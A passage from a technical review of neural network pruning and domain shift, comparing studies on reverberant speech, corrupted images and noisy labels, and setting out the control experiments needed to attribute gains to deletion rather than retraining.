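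Selection clearly mattered there, even though Aagaard and Detlefsen chose the layers using the same recordings on which they tested the result. But even the best selection reduced accuracy, so a score can be far better than chance at choosing what to delete without the deletion improving accuracy. Whole layers are also much larger than 41 neurons. In a layer of 2,048, deleting a small share of neurons at random might work almost as well as choosing them carefully.

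All the recognisers were also pruned from one dense network. If that network had unusually harmful neurons, pruning a second one trained from a different random start might bring no gain. Mitra and Franco report a spread over three runs for most of the development results, but its source is puzzling. The magnitude score depends only on the weights, so on a fixed network it picks the same neurons every time, and the pruned network then gives the same answers to the same recordings. The spread should therefore be zero, but for magnitude pruning in the real room it is between 0.4 and 0.9 points, depending on the deletion.

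Something must have differed between the runs. Mitra and Franco write that they trained each model three times, starting every experiment from the same baseline. They describe no retraining between deletion and testing, so the results look like the effect of deletion alone. But their statement about training each model three times may mean that they retrained the pruned networks, in which case some of the gain could come from the additional training. Checking this would require giving the dense network the same training with nothing deleted, and the paper reports no such result.

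The experiment also covers only one kind of mismatch, distant speech in reverberant rooms, with a change of accent in the simulated part. The effect of pruning can depend on the kind of mismatch. Pimentel and colleagues found that wav2vec 2.0 began to degrade badly when more than 15% of its weights were pruned for recordings in medium-sized reverberant rooms, and more than 20% for recordings with background noise. Mitra and Franco's network had trained on noise, so nobody knows whether its low-saliency neurons would be harmful, useful or irrelevant under other unfamiliar conditions.

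Finally, the deletions depended partly on data from the new domain. Mitra and Franco used no reverberant speech to compute the saliency scores, but they chose the 8% and 4% levels after seeing how each level performed on reverberant development recordings. An engineer without such recordings could copy those percentages but couldn't tell whether they suited a different network. This objection applies less to the 2% deletion in the first layer, which was the smallest tried.

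### Updating the neurons instead of deleting them

Mitra and Franco also tried retraining the neurons at the two ends of the ranking. If these neurons aren't needed for close-microphone speech, retraining them might help the network handle reverberation. As in their 2017 work, they trained the dense network further on reverberant recordings, using labels the network itself had produced. They updated the whole network in one version and, in another, only the high-saliency and low-saliency neurons of the first two layers, as ranked by mutual information.

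They also tried two versions that mixed in about half of the original training speech. One updated the selected neurons first and then the whole network on the mixture, and the other trained the whole network on the mixture from the start.

| Network | In-domain | Simulated, development | Real, development | Simulated, test | Real, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, not adapted | 9.1 | 39.3 | 42.4 | 37.8 | 46.9 |
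| Everything updated, reverberant speech only | 15.3 | 24.8 | 33.2 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| Selected neurons updated, reverberant speech only | 12.6 | 23.9 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 35.9 |
| Selected neurons, then everything on the mixture | 9.5 | 22.2 | 32.2 | 20.8 | 35.7 |
| Everything on the mixture | 9.5 | 22.0 | 31.5 | 20.6 | 34.7 |

Updating the selected neurons cut the real-room error by 9.6 points on the development set and 11 on the test set, whereas deleting neurons chosen by the same score from the same two layers cut it by only 1.4 and 3.5. Training on reverberant speech therefore reduced the error several times as much as deletion did, even though the labels were often wrong. The low-scoring neurons looked dispensable, but keeping them as spare capacity for this training helped more than removing any harm they caused.

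Gu, Feng and Xie (2021), in *Pruning-then-Expanding Model for Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, found a sharper version of this contrast. They pruned translation networks trained mostly on news and evaluated them with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations (higher is better). For Chinese to English, deleting low-importance neurons and their weights, about a fifth of all parameters, lowered the score from 23.3 to 18.4 on news and from 10.0 to 9.7 on academic theses, the new domain. Scores also fell in both domains for the other two language pairs.

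Gu and colleagues then trained the remaining network to imitate the original, put the deleted parts back and trained only those parts on the theses. The scores rose to 22.6 on news and 15.9 on theses. Training the whole network on theses gave a slightly higher thesis score of 17.1, but the news score fell to 13.8. Neurons that were unimportant for the old domain were again worth keeping for the new one.

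In the speech experiment, too, selective updating mainly reduced forgetting. The recogniser's in-domain error rose by 3.5 points, compared with 6.2 when the whole network was updated. The advantage on real reverberant speech was only 0.4 points on the development set and 1.2 on the test set.

Updating fewer neurons might be enough to reduce forgetting, even if they weren't chosen by saliency. Mitra and Franco did not update a random group of the same size, or a group from the middle of the ranking. Other speech work suggests that the choice of what to update can matter. In *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026), updating only a recogniser's decoder left its English error at 18.27%, while updating only its encoder raised it to 31.26%, worse than updating everything. So a partial update doesn't automatically protect old abilities, and a random group would have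 been an informative comparison.

Selective updating also lost its advantage when the original training speech was available. The network whose selected neurons were updated first did no better in-domain than the one trained on the mixture from the start, and it made slightly more errors on all four sets of reverberant recordings.

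## Corrupted images: one study finds harm, another finds gains

The speech experiment covered one dense network and one kind of mismatch. Image studies have covered far more networks and kinds of mismatch, because Hendrycks and Dietterich published their corruptions for anyone to use. Many of these studies use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted copies of the test photographs. In 2021, two groups tested pruned networks on CIFAR-10-C. One advised engineers not to prune at all if the data might shift unexpectedly, while the other reported that some kinds of pruning make networks more robust.

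### Prune potential and excess error

The warning comes from *Lost in Pruning*, in which Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues measured how far they could prune a network before its error rose. They call this limit the network's prune potential. For data from a source $\mathcal{D}$, it is the largest sparsity $s$ at which

$$\text{error}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{pruned to } s) - \text{error}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{dense}) \le 0.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

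Suppose a dense network misclassifies 8% of clean photographs and 20% of foggy ones, and pruning may raise either error by at most 0.5 percentage points. If the error on clean photographs stays at or below 8.5% until 85% of the weights are gone, the prune potential for those photographs is 85%. The error on foggy photographs might reach its limit of 20.5% with only 60% of the weights gone, which would make the prune potential for them 60%.

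Their other measure, excess error, is the error on shifted data minus the error on ordinary data. They looked at how much pruning changes it:

$$\Delta = \bigl[\text{error}_{\mathcal{D}'} - \text{error}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigr]_{\text{pruned}} - \bigl[\text{error}_{\mathcal{D}'} - \text{error}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigr]_{\text{dense}}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the ordinary data and $\mathcal{D}'$ is the shifted data. For ResNet20, a small image network, $\Delta$ rose above 2 points with weight pruning and above 3 points with filter pruning.

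Neither measure can show that pruning helps. Prune potential records only whether the error stayed below a limit, so a pruned network that makes far fewer mistakes in fog than the dense one counts the same as a pruned network that makes just as many.

Excess error can mislead in both directions. It can shrink because pruning has worsened performance on ordinary data. For this reason, Liebenwein and colleagues dismissed as spurious the apparent improvement from filter pruning in DeeplabV3, a network that labels every pixel of a picture. Excess error can also grow when performance hasn't worsened. After they removed 98% of the weights of VGG16 and retrained it, its error on clean photographs fell from 7.2% to 6.2%. If its error on corrupted photographs had stayed the same, the excess error would have risen by one percentage point.

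### Nine networks and four scores

Liebenwein and colleagues tested six networks on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet, and DeeplabV3 on a collection of street, animal and household scenes. They trained each network fully, removed some of its weights or filters, and retrained it for as long as they had first trained it. They then repeated the pruning and retraining. For the tests on corrupted images, they used the middle level of severity.

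They ranked weights either by size alone or by size multiplied by the input the weight receives, since size alone ignores how large that input is. Similarly, they ranked filters either by the total size of their weights or by an estimate of each filter's largest effect on the next layer. The scores that use inputs need a small batch of ordinary images, and none of the four scores uses corrupted images.

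The table gives prune potential as a percentage, first on clean images and then averaged over the corruption types. The figures for filters are also percentages of all weights.

| Network | Weights, by size | Weights, by size and input | Filters, by size | Filters, by size and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9 → 66.7 | 86.4 → 70.4 | 65.0 → 55.3 | 66.5 → 53.9 |
| ResNet110 | 96.3 → 77.9 | 96.5 → 78.8 | 88.1 → 68.5 | 92.2 → 71.6 |
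| VGG16 | 98.0 → 80.9 | 98.0 → 80.7 | 85.4 → 66.3 | 95.0 → 77.9 |
| DenseNet22 | 79.8 → 76.0 | 79.8 → 74.1 | 47.4 → 58.2 | 51.8 → 59.6 |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0 → 95.7 | 95.3 → 94.1 | 86.2 → 75.7 | 86.9 → 86.6 |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8 → 63.6 | 81.6 → 57.8 | 13.7 → 13.5 | 30.4 → 22.5 |
| ResNet101 (ImageNet) | 81.6 → 76.8 | 81.6 → 70.7 | 53.1 → 33.5 | 50.3 → 43.0 |

Pruning VGG16 as far as its performance on clean test images allows would take it well past the point where its errors on corrupted images begin to rise. Results on some corruption types were also worse than the averages suggest. When Liebenwein and colleagues pruned weights by size, six of the nine networks had a prune potential of zero on at least one corruption type, meaning that every level of pruning they tried raised the error by more than half a point. For ResNet20, this happened with several kinds of random noise, but the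 network tolerated about as much pruning on heavily JPEG-compressed photographs as on clean ones.

WRN16-8 was the main exception. It could lose 90% of its weights even on its worst corruption. It is wider and shallower than the other networks, and Liebenwein and colleagues suggest that wide layers may spread noise across many filters, while having fewer layers gives the noise less chance to grow. Kruschke's 1989 warning about narrow layers rested on a similar idea.

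On corrupted images, all nine networks could lose a larger share by weight pruning than by filter pruning when size was the score. Most of that difference was already present on clean images. Corruption reduced the share that could be removed more for filters than for weights in only five of the nine networks, and DenseNet22 could lose more of its filters on corrupted images than on clean ones. These results give a reason to expect less from removing whole filters, but they don't show that filters are especially important for unfamiliar data.

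The choice of score made little difference to weight pruning on the CIFAR-10 networks. For filter pruning, the score that uses inputs did better than magnitude on corrupted images in eight of the nine networks, by more than ten points for VGG16 and WRN16-8. Similarly, magnitude was the least helpful score for the first layer in the speech experiment. But the magnitude method removed the same share of filters from every layer, while the other method set each layer's share by how much pruning that layer could tolerate, which may account for much of its advantage.

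Liebenwein and colleagues also tested whether pruning turns a network into a different classifier. For each test image, they identified the 10% of pixels that the original dense network relied on most, and showed only those pixels to other networks. The pruned versions still recognised the object with confidence, but a separately trained dense network did not. The pruned networks also agreed with the original network on noisy images more often than the separately trained one did. This fits Reed and Marks's suggestion that pruning preserves most of a network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

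### Training on damaged images

Liebenwein and colleagues also tested whether training on corrupted images helps pruned networks handle them. They included eight corruption types in both the original training and the retraining, then tested on seven others. When weights were pruned by size, ResNet20's prune potential on the unseen corruptions averaged 84.7%, compared with 66.7% in the earlier test. On its worst unseen corruption it was 72.6%, compared with zero before. VGG16's prune potential was higher, averaging 97.0% with a minimum of 96.8%.

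The remedy worked less well for filters. With filters ranked by size, the prune potential on corrupted images was lower than before in four of the six networks. VGG16's fell from 66.3% to 41.5% and DenseNet22's from 58.2% to 20.0%. The two sets of corruptions differ, and a dense network trained on damaged images is harder to match, so a lower prune potential does not necessarily mean more errors. Still, Sietsma and Dow noticed in 1991 that networks trained with noise have fewer unneeded neurons, and the same may be true of these filters.

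The unseen corruptions also came from the same four families as those used in training: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Liebenwein and colleagues expect a larger loss if the new data differ more sharply. They therefore advise pruning fully only when training can cover every expected shift, moderately when it can cover some, and not at all when the shift is unpredictable.

### Six ways to prune

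Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that such warnings came from pruning the wrong way or from pruning networks that were too small. Another of these warnings came from Hooker and colleagues, who gradually pruned a ResNet-50 during training. Its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs fell by as much as 40%, while its accuracy on clean ones stayed high.

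To test their suspicion, Diffenderfer and colleagues took five networks of different sizes and removed 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% or 95% of their weights with each of six procedures. They ran each combination five times, producing 750 pruned networks. All six procedures remove individual weights.

Two of the procedures are traditional. For one-time pruning with fine-tuning, the researchers trained a network for 160 passes through the data, deleted the smallest weights all at once, and retrained for 40 passes in small steps. Gradual magnitude pruning also deletes the smallest weights, but a few at a time during training, so the network can adjust.

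Two other procedures, both called rewinding, need much more training. After a full training run, they delete the smallest fifth of the remaining weights, retrain the network almost from the beginning, and repeat. Thirteen rounds leave about 5% of the weights, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$. Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights to the values they had early in the first run. Learning-rate rewinding keeps their trained values and resets only the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, to its higher early level.

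The last two, edge-popup and biprop, never train the weights. They start with random values and use the training data to learn which weights to delete. The remaining network can classify images about as well as a trained network. Biprop also reduces the remaining weights to two values, and in the main comparison Diffenderfer and colleagues started edge-popup from two-valued weights as well.

Across the five networks, the two traditional procedures lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. Rewinding raised it moderately, and pruning a random network raised it most, though sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy in per cent, from a related set of runs trained on clean photographs.

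| Procedure | Corrupted, 80% removed | Corrupted, 90% removed | Corrupted, 95% removed | Clean, 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense network) | 73.7 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 95.1 |
| One-time pruning, fine-tuning | 73.6 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 93.4 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 73.0 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 93.9 |
| Weight rewinding | 74.4 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 95.1 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 95.7 |
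| Edge-popup | 74.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 92.7 |
| Biprop | 74.3 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 92.1 |

Learning-rate rewinding did best on this network. At 90% sparsity, it cut the error on corrupted images from 26.3% to 23.9%, a relative reduction of 9%, which is close to Mitra and Franco's best result on reverberant speech. The comparison probably understates the gain, because the dense network was a variant that Diffenderfer and colleagues had found to be more accurate and more robust than the standard ResNet-18 used in the rewinding runs.

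Edge-popup and biprop lost their advantage here at 95% sparsity, but whether they kept it on other networks depended partly on network size. At that sparsity, edge-popup lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 71.2% to 69.0% in ResNeXt-29, which has about 5 million weights, but raised it from 74.6% to 75.9% in a double-width ResNet-18 with about 45 million. This supports the idea that heavy pruning can help only if the network is large enough.

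The differences between pruning procedures also appear outside CIFAR-10-C. To check whether that test set happened to contain the kinds of damage that suit pruned networks, Diffenderfer and colleagues added regular wave patterns to the test photographs, from broad bands of light and dark to very fine stripes. In an eight-layer network with 80% of the weights removed, edge-popup and biprop reduced the error for nearly every pattern, by up to 50 points. The traditional procedures increased it for many patterns, by up to ten points.

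As in the speech experiment, though, better training data had a much larger effect than pruning. When Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the dense ResNet-18 with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each photograph, its accuracy on corrupted images rose from 73.7% to 89.2%. AugMix leaves out the alterations that overlap with CIFAR-10-C, so the network was not trained on the test corruptions. With AugMix, learning-rate rewinding added less than a point, and edge-popup at 90% sparsity lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

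### The same score and sparsity, with different retraining

Learning-rate rewinding and one-time pruning with fine-tuning both delete the smallest weights, but at 95% sparsity their ResNet-18 accuracies on corrupted images differ by more than seven points. To find out why, Diffenderfer and colleagues turned one procedure into the other step by step. One-time pruning with fine-tuning gave 68.0% accuracy. Fine-tuning for longer, with nothing else changed, gave 70.9%. Restarting the learning rate at its high early level gave 72.6%. Spreading the deletions over four or more rounds, with retraining after each, gave at least 75%.

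Every version of the network ended up with the same share of its weights, chosen by the same score, but only the last beat the dense network's 73.7%. The score and the sparsity are therefore not enough to predict whether pruning helps or harms. Someone who had tried only the first version would have concluded that deleting small weights damages robustness.

Extra rounds may help for at least two reasons. The ranking is more accurate when engineers recompute it after each deletion, as Sharma and colleagues found for neurons. The network also trains for much longer. With 13 rounds, each restarting 12 passes into a 160-pass schedule, it trains for $14 \times 160 - 13 \times 12 = 2{,}084$ passes, about 13 times as many as the dense network. Separating the two explanations would require giving a dense network the same extra training.

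### Why the two studies are compatible

Diffenderfer and colleagues blamed earlier warnings on unsuitable procedures and small networks. The procedure explains Hooker and colleagues' result fairly well, since they used gradual magnitude pruning, but it does not explain the result in *Lost in Pruning*. In that study, Liebenwein and colleagues kept the trained weights, restarted the whole learning-rate schedule after every deletion and repeated the cycle many times. This is almost exactly learning-rate rewinding, the procedure that did best on ResNet-18.

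Network size is a better explanation. Despite its name, ResNet20 has only about 0.3 million weights, compared with about 11 million for ResNet-18. The two studies agree well on WRN16-8, which is about as large as ResNet-18 and could lose 90% of its weights without notable harm on any corruption. But size can't fully explain the difference, because VGG16 is larger still and its prune potential fell by 17 points.

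The rest of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Diffenderfer and colleagues report accuracy averaged over all corruptions, while Liebenwein and colleagues looked for the point at which each corruption begins to cause extra errors. Suppose a pruned network gains 3 points on 12 corruption types and loses 1 point on the other three. Its average accuracy rises by 2.2 points, so it succeeds by the first measure. By the second, it fails on three corruption types, and the 12 improvements don't count. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the network will face a mixture of conditions or only one.

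Neither study repeats Mitra and Franco's speech experiment on images. Edge-popup and biprop produce robust networks by deletion alone, but they delete weights from a randomly initialized network, not a trained one. The rewinding results come from removing individual weights and fully retraining the network over many rounds. Liebenwein and colleagues did remove whole filters from trained networks, but they retrained afterwards and used measures that cannot show a gain. An image version of the speech experiment would delete a small share of filters from a trained network and test it on corrupted photographs without retraining.

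### Measurements since 2024

Newer studies have also found both harm and gains. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) confirm the harm most clearly, in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They gradually removed 80% or 90% of a network's weights over 220 passes of training and compared several scores based on curvature, including Optimal Brain Damage. The table gives accuracy on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and from a 100-class part of ImageNet.

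| Method | CIFAR-10, 80% removed | CIFAR-10, 90% removed | ImageNet, 80% removed | ImageNet, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 78.2 | 78.2 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 75.8 | 75.5 | 40.9 | 39.6 |
| Hessian-aware pruning | 75.1 | 75.9 | 42.1 | 39.4 |
| AdaSAP | 72.4 | 67.7 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| Ueno and colleagues' method | 77.8 | 77.7 | 44.5 | 43.2 |

Every pruned network had lower average accuracy than the dense one, although the best result at 80% sparsity was too close to the dense network's to establish a difference. Testing only on clean images would have missed much of the damage. With Hessian-aware pruning at 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on clean CIFAR-10 photographs but by 2.3 points on corrupted ones.

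Ueno and colleagues changed both the score and the training. They trained the network to find weights where small disturbances barely raise the error, and enlarged those disturbances as the network shrank. Their score multiplies a weight's curvature by its size, where Optimal Brain Damage uses half the curvature times the size squared. For a weight of 0.1 with curvature 10 and a weight of 1.0 with curvature 0.5, Optimal Brain Damage gives scores of 0.05 and 0.25 and deletes the small weight, while the new score gives 1.0 and 0.5 and deletes the large one.

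Most of the gain came from the new score. With the training method held fixed, replacing Optimal Brain Damage with the new score raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.6% to 42.9% at 90% sparsity, and the change in training added another 0.3 points. The new score protects large weights less strongly, which may help if, as Sazdar and colleagues suggest, large weights encode peculiarities of the training domain. Ueno and colleagues did not test this explanation, nor did they include plain magnitude or random deletion. But their results show that the choice of score can matter a good deal under heavy pruning, even when no score makes the pruned network better than the dense one.

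Lighter sparsity looks more promising. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) studies networks that are sparse throughout training and keep changing which connections they use. These networks could consistently beat densely trained ones on corrupted images and videos, particularly with 10% to 50% of the connections missing. Like edge-popup, this method doesn't prune a trained dense network, so the result is evidence that sparse networks can be robust but little evidence about the effect of pruning a trained one.

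In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) started with trained versions of ResNet-50, VGG-19 and the small network MobileNetV2, and gradually removed half the weights during further training. They calculated each pruned network's error on every corruption as a percentage of the original network's error, then averaged the percentages, so a score below 100% means pruning reduced error. The pruned networks averaged 88% on CIFAR-10-C and 98% on CIFAR-100-C, a harder version with 100 classes.

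The 12% reduction in errors on CIFAR-10-C is larger than any improvement in the speech experiment, and it came from gradual pruning, which had done harm in the work of Diffenderfer and colleagues. However, the gain varied across networks. MobileNetV2 scored 105, so pruning made it worse, and the other two networks must have averaged about 79.

Much of the gain probably wasn't specific to corrupted images. Average error on clean CIFAR-10 photographs also fell, from 14.8% to 11.8%, a larger relative reduction than on corrupted ones. The original networks had room to improve, since VGG-19 was only 72% accurate on clean CIFAR-10, compared with about 93% for the VGG16 in *Lost in Pruning*. Da Silva and colleagues also stopped the other training runs early when progress stalled, but let the pruning runs finish. They also retrained the same networks with a method that forces groups of weights to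 share a single value and deletes nothing. The averages were then 90 on CIFAR-10-C and 97 on CIFAR-100-C, almost the same as with pruning.

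## Is it the deletion that helps? Experiments that change what is removed

Da Silva and colleagues got almost the same improvement from a method that deletes nothing as from pruning, so something other than deletion may cause the gains. Two groups tested this by changing one part of the pruning procedure at a time. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, varied which filters they deleted and then put the deleted filters back. Jin and colleagues ran a whole pruning schedule without deleting anything.

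Both groups measured accuracy on ordinary test images from the same collections as the training images, so their results are evidence about how pruning works but only indirectly about domain mismatch. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that, for networks made by deleting weights from a random network, accuracy on ordinary images can fall as accuracy on images with fine-grained damage rises.

### Deleting the largest filters

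Bartoldson and colleagues trained two image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and deleted filters at intervals during training. They ranked VGG11's filters by the size of their weights and ResNet18's by the size of their outputs, then removed the smallest, the largest or a random selection. Within each network, they removed the same number of filters from the same four layers in every version, so final size could not explain differences in final accuracy. They removed the filters in many small steps in some versions and in a few large steps in others.

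For each deletion, they calculated the share of accuracy that the network lost on the spot:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{t_{\text{before}} - t_{\text{after}}}{t_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{before}}$ and $t_{\text{after}}$ are the test accuracies immediately before and after the deletion. If the deletion lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, the instability is 25% and the stability is 75%.

Most saliency scores are meant to keep instability low. Bartoldson and colleagues found that less stable versions of a network were more accurate after training had recovered the accuracy lost to pruning. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 in VGG11 and −0.43 in ResNet18. It strengthened to −0.88 and −0.65 with scores that gave a wider range of stabilities.

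The ResNet18 results show both the effect and its limit. The top three rows are averages of ten runs, while the bottom three rows are averages of only three.

| Filters deleted | Step size | Share of network deleted | Average stability | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Small | 46% | 99.96% | 87.65% |
| Smallest | Large | 46% | 99.47% | 87.72% |
| Largest | Large | 46% | 98.90% | 88.03% |
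| Smallest | Small | 59% | 99.94% | 87.52% |
| Smallest | Large | 59% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest | Large | 59% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

Removing the largest filters gave the best result when 46% of the network was deleted, but the worst when 59% was deleted. The two most accurate versions had almost the same stability, although one had lost its smallest filters and the other its largest. In this experiment, then, the size of the disturbance predicted the outcome better than the saliency of the deleted filters did. The differences are small, though, with the best and worst versions about 55 images apart on a test set of 10,000.

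Mitra and Franco also lowered error by deleting high-saliency neurons, but the similarity may be superficial because they don't describe any later training that could have repaired the network.

### Putting the filters back

If pruning helps by making a network smaller, restoring the deleted parts should undo the benefit. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on VGG11. They temporarily set the largest filters to zero, on the same schedule they had used for deleting them, and then let them start learning again. Zeroing the filters for 50 batches, about an eighth of a pass through the training data, gave nearly the same final accuracy as deleting them permanently.

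When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the restored filters at the end of training, accuracy dropped markedly, so the network had gone back to using them. In another version, the filters returned with the values they had held before the interruption, and the benefit was again similar. Adding random noise to the filters' weights, without zeroing anything, also raised accuracy substantially when the noise continued for 1,105 batches, or nearly three passes through the training data.

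Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that pruning during training works as a form of noise injection, which engineers have long used to limit overfitting. The best-known method, dropout, multiplies each neuron's output by 1 with probability $p$ and by 0 otherwise, with a new random draw at every step, so no neuron can rely on any particular other neuron. Pruning is the extreme case, in which $p$ is zero for the chosen filters and stays zero. Training then adjusts the remaining filters to work without the pruned ones, and these adjustments remain useful if the pruned filters return.

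They also found that networks that had gone through less stable pruning tolerated larger changes to their weights before the test error rose by a set amount, and that more tolerant networks tended to be more accurate. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across pruned networks, so the tolerance may not cause the gain.

The benefit also depended on how the networks were trained. In the main experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues left out two standard protections against overfitting: weight decay, which keeps weights small, and random alterations to the training photographs. They did this partly to make any effect of pruning easier to see. When they put both back, less stable pruning still did better than more stable pruning, but the pruned networks no longer beat the unpruned one on average.

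With a gentler schedule, ResNet18 was about equally accurate with and without pruning. Deleting 10% of each layer gave 94.41% accuracy, deleting 6% gave 94.25%, and deleting nothing gave 94.35%. On CIFAR-100, deleting the largest filters gave 73.41%, against 73.28% with no pruning. Pruning seems to add little when the training procedure already limits overfitting well, as Caruana and colleagues' results with early stopping would also suggest.

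Some evidence suggests that noise without deletion also helps on unfamiliar data. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) corrupted the training images with noise during one pass in every six and deleted nothing. On CIFAR-100, error fell from 25.7% to 24.9% on ordinary images and from 52.6% to 47.5% on corrupted ones. Most of the gain remained when they excluded the test corruptions that were themselves noise. When a ResNet-50 was retrained in a similar way on ImageNet, its error on ImageNet-R, a collection of altered renditions of familiar objects, fell from 63.2% to 61.8%.

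These gains are as large as many in the pruning literature. However, Wiemann and colleagues added noise to the images, not the filters, so they show that a disturbance during training can improve robustness, but not that pruning improves it in the same way.

### Retraining without deleting

Jin and colleagues studied learning-rate rewinding, the procedure that did best on corrupted images in ResNet-18. They ran all of its many extra rounds of training but skipped the deletions, to separate the effects of the two.

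For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the result was indistinguishable from pruning until only about 1% of the weights remained. The table gives percentage test errors for four networks, using the version of each method that did best on held-out training images. The dash marks a figure the paper doesn't tabulate.

| Procedure | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
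|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.2 | 6.6 | 30.3 | – |
| Smallest weights deleted, retrained | 7.7 | 5.9 | 29.9 | 23.4 |
| Random weights deleted, retrained | 8.1 | 6.4 | 30.2 | 23.9 |
| Nothing deleted, retrained | 7.6 | 6.0 | 29.0 | 23.4 |

The extra training accounts for the whole improvement over ordinary training. Jin and colleagues also found that the best pruned networks fitted their training examples at least as well as the dense ones did, which is the opposite of what the overfitting argument predicts.

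The last row suggests that retraining lowered the error, that deleting small weights did no harm, and that deleting random weights reduced the improvement. The first three rows alone would wrongly suggest that removing the right weights lowers the error, because deleting the smallest weights beat both ordinary training and random deletion. A random-deletion control can show that a score is a good way to choose which weights to delete, but not that deleting weights is better than deleting none.

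Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024), in *Cyclic Sparse Training*, confirmed that dense networks usually outperform pruned ones when both get the same repeated training. They also found that repeatedly raising the learning rate worked better than one long cycle with the same number of passes. A fair control therefore needs the same learning-rate schedule as the pruned network, not just the same amount of training.

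Retraining also makes the choice of score matter less. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) compared seven scores for removing channels and found none clearly best. It also reports that the advantage of the more advanced scores disappeared after more than about 25 passes of retraining.

The clearest contrast comes from Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*. They removed half the weights from most layers of a 72-billion-parameter language model. Without further adjustment, the model averaged 51.1% on a set of question-answering tasks when they chose the weights by magnitude, and 69.3% when they used Wanda, a score that also accounts for the magnitude of the inputs. They then adjusted the remaining weights, one block of layers at a time, so that each block's output matched the unpruned model's. This raised the averages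 to 69.0% for magnitude and 69.9% for Wanda.

The pruning score can still matter when few weights are left. Gadhikar and colleagues removed a random set of connections before training and compared the resulting networks with networks pruned by magnitude in stages. The random networks were slightly more accurate with 59% of the weights missing (92.2% against 92.0%), but much less accurate with 95% missing (85.7% against 89.1%).

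### Wrong labels, where deletion does help

So far, nothing here shows a benefit from deletion itself. Jin and colleagues found one when they gave some of the training photographs a random wrong label. The test labels stayed correct. These are the test errors for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Procedure | No wrong labels | 15% wrong | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.6 | 17.5 | 31.5 | 62.7 |
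| Nothing deleted, retrained | 6.0 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 59.5 |
| Smallest weights deleted, retrained | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 25.3 |
| Random weights deleted, retrained | 6.4 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Narrower network, ordinary training | 6.7 | 14.3 | 17.4 | 26.8 |

Jin and colleagues report that pruning improved on ordinary training by 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 percentage points at the three noise levels, though their tabulated errors imply a gain of about 37 points at the highest level. Retraining without deletion produced only about three points of the gain at each of the two higher levels. The effect was unusually strong in VGG-16, but pruning also beat the no-deletion control on 9 of the 13 combinations of network and noise level they tried. On ImageNet, with 15% of labels wrong, the control did slightly better than pruning.

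Deletion helps by leaving the network enough capacity to learn the general pattern but not to memorise all the exceptions. When 15% of the training labels were wrong, the dense VGG-16 memorised them, typically giving each wrong label a probability of about 94%. After pruning and retraining, that figure fell to about 4%, while the probability given to correct labels fell only from about 97% to 73%.

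Another test supports this account. Jin and colleagues discarded the training examples that the pruned network got wrong and trained a dense network on the rest. The dense network's test errors were 8.8%, 10.1% and 17.8% at the three noise levels, lower than the pruned network's. The network's full size therefore did no harm once those examples were removed.

Having fewer weights mattered much more than which ones were removed. In VGG-16, deleting weights at random or training a narrower network gave most of the same benefit. Random deletion did better than deleting the smallest weights in nine of the 13 noisy combinations. So even where removing weights clearly lowers the error, the results give little reason to think the removed weights have to be the least salient.

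Wrong labels are a kind of mismatch, since the training labels follow a different rule from the test labels. Reverberation is a different kind, because Mitra and Franco's recogniser learned nothing false about echoes from its close-microphone recordings, which contained hardly any. Jin and colleagues' result with wrong labels would carry over to reverberation if the recogniser had memorised quirks of its training recordings and if those quirks also made it less accurate in echoing rooms. Even then, the result would support keeping a network small during training rather than deletion itself, because Jin and colleagues didn't test whether deletion makes a network forget what it has memorised before retraining begins.

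### Controls for a claim about unfamiliar data

Suppose that an engineer prunes a network, retrains it and finds a lower error on out-of-domain data. The experiments above suggest four further networks to test on the same data:

| Comparison network | What follows if it does as well as the pruned one |
|---|---|
| Nothing deleted, same retraining schedule | The training explains the gain |
| The same number of parts deleted at random from each layer | The saliency score isn't needed |
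| The highest-scoring parts deleted | Low saliency isn't what makes a part worth deleting |
| The same parts deleted for a while, then restored | The network doesn't have to be smaller |

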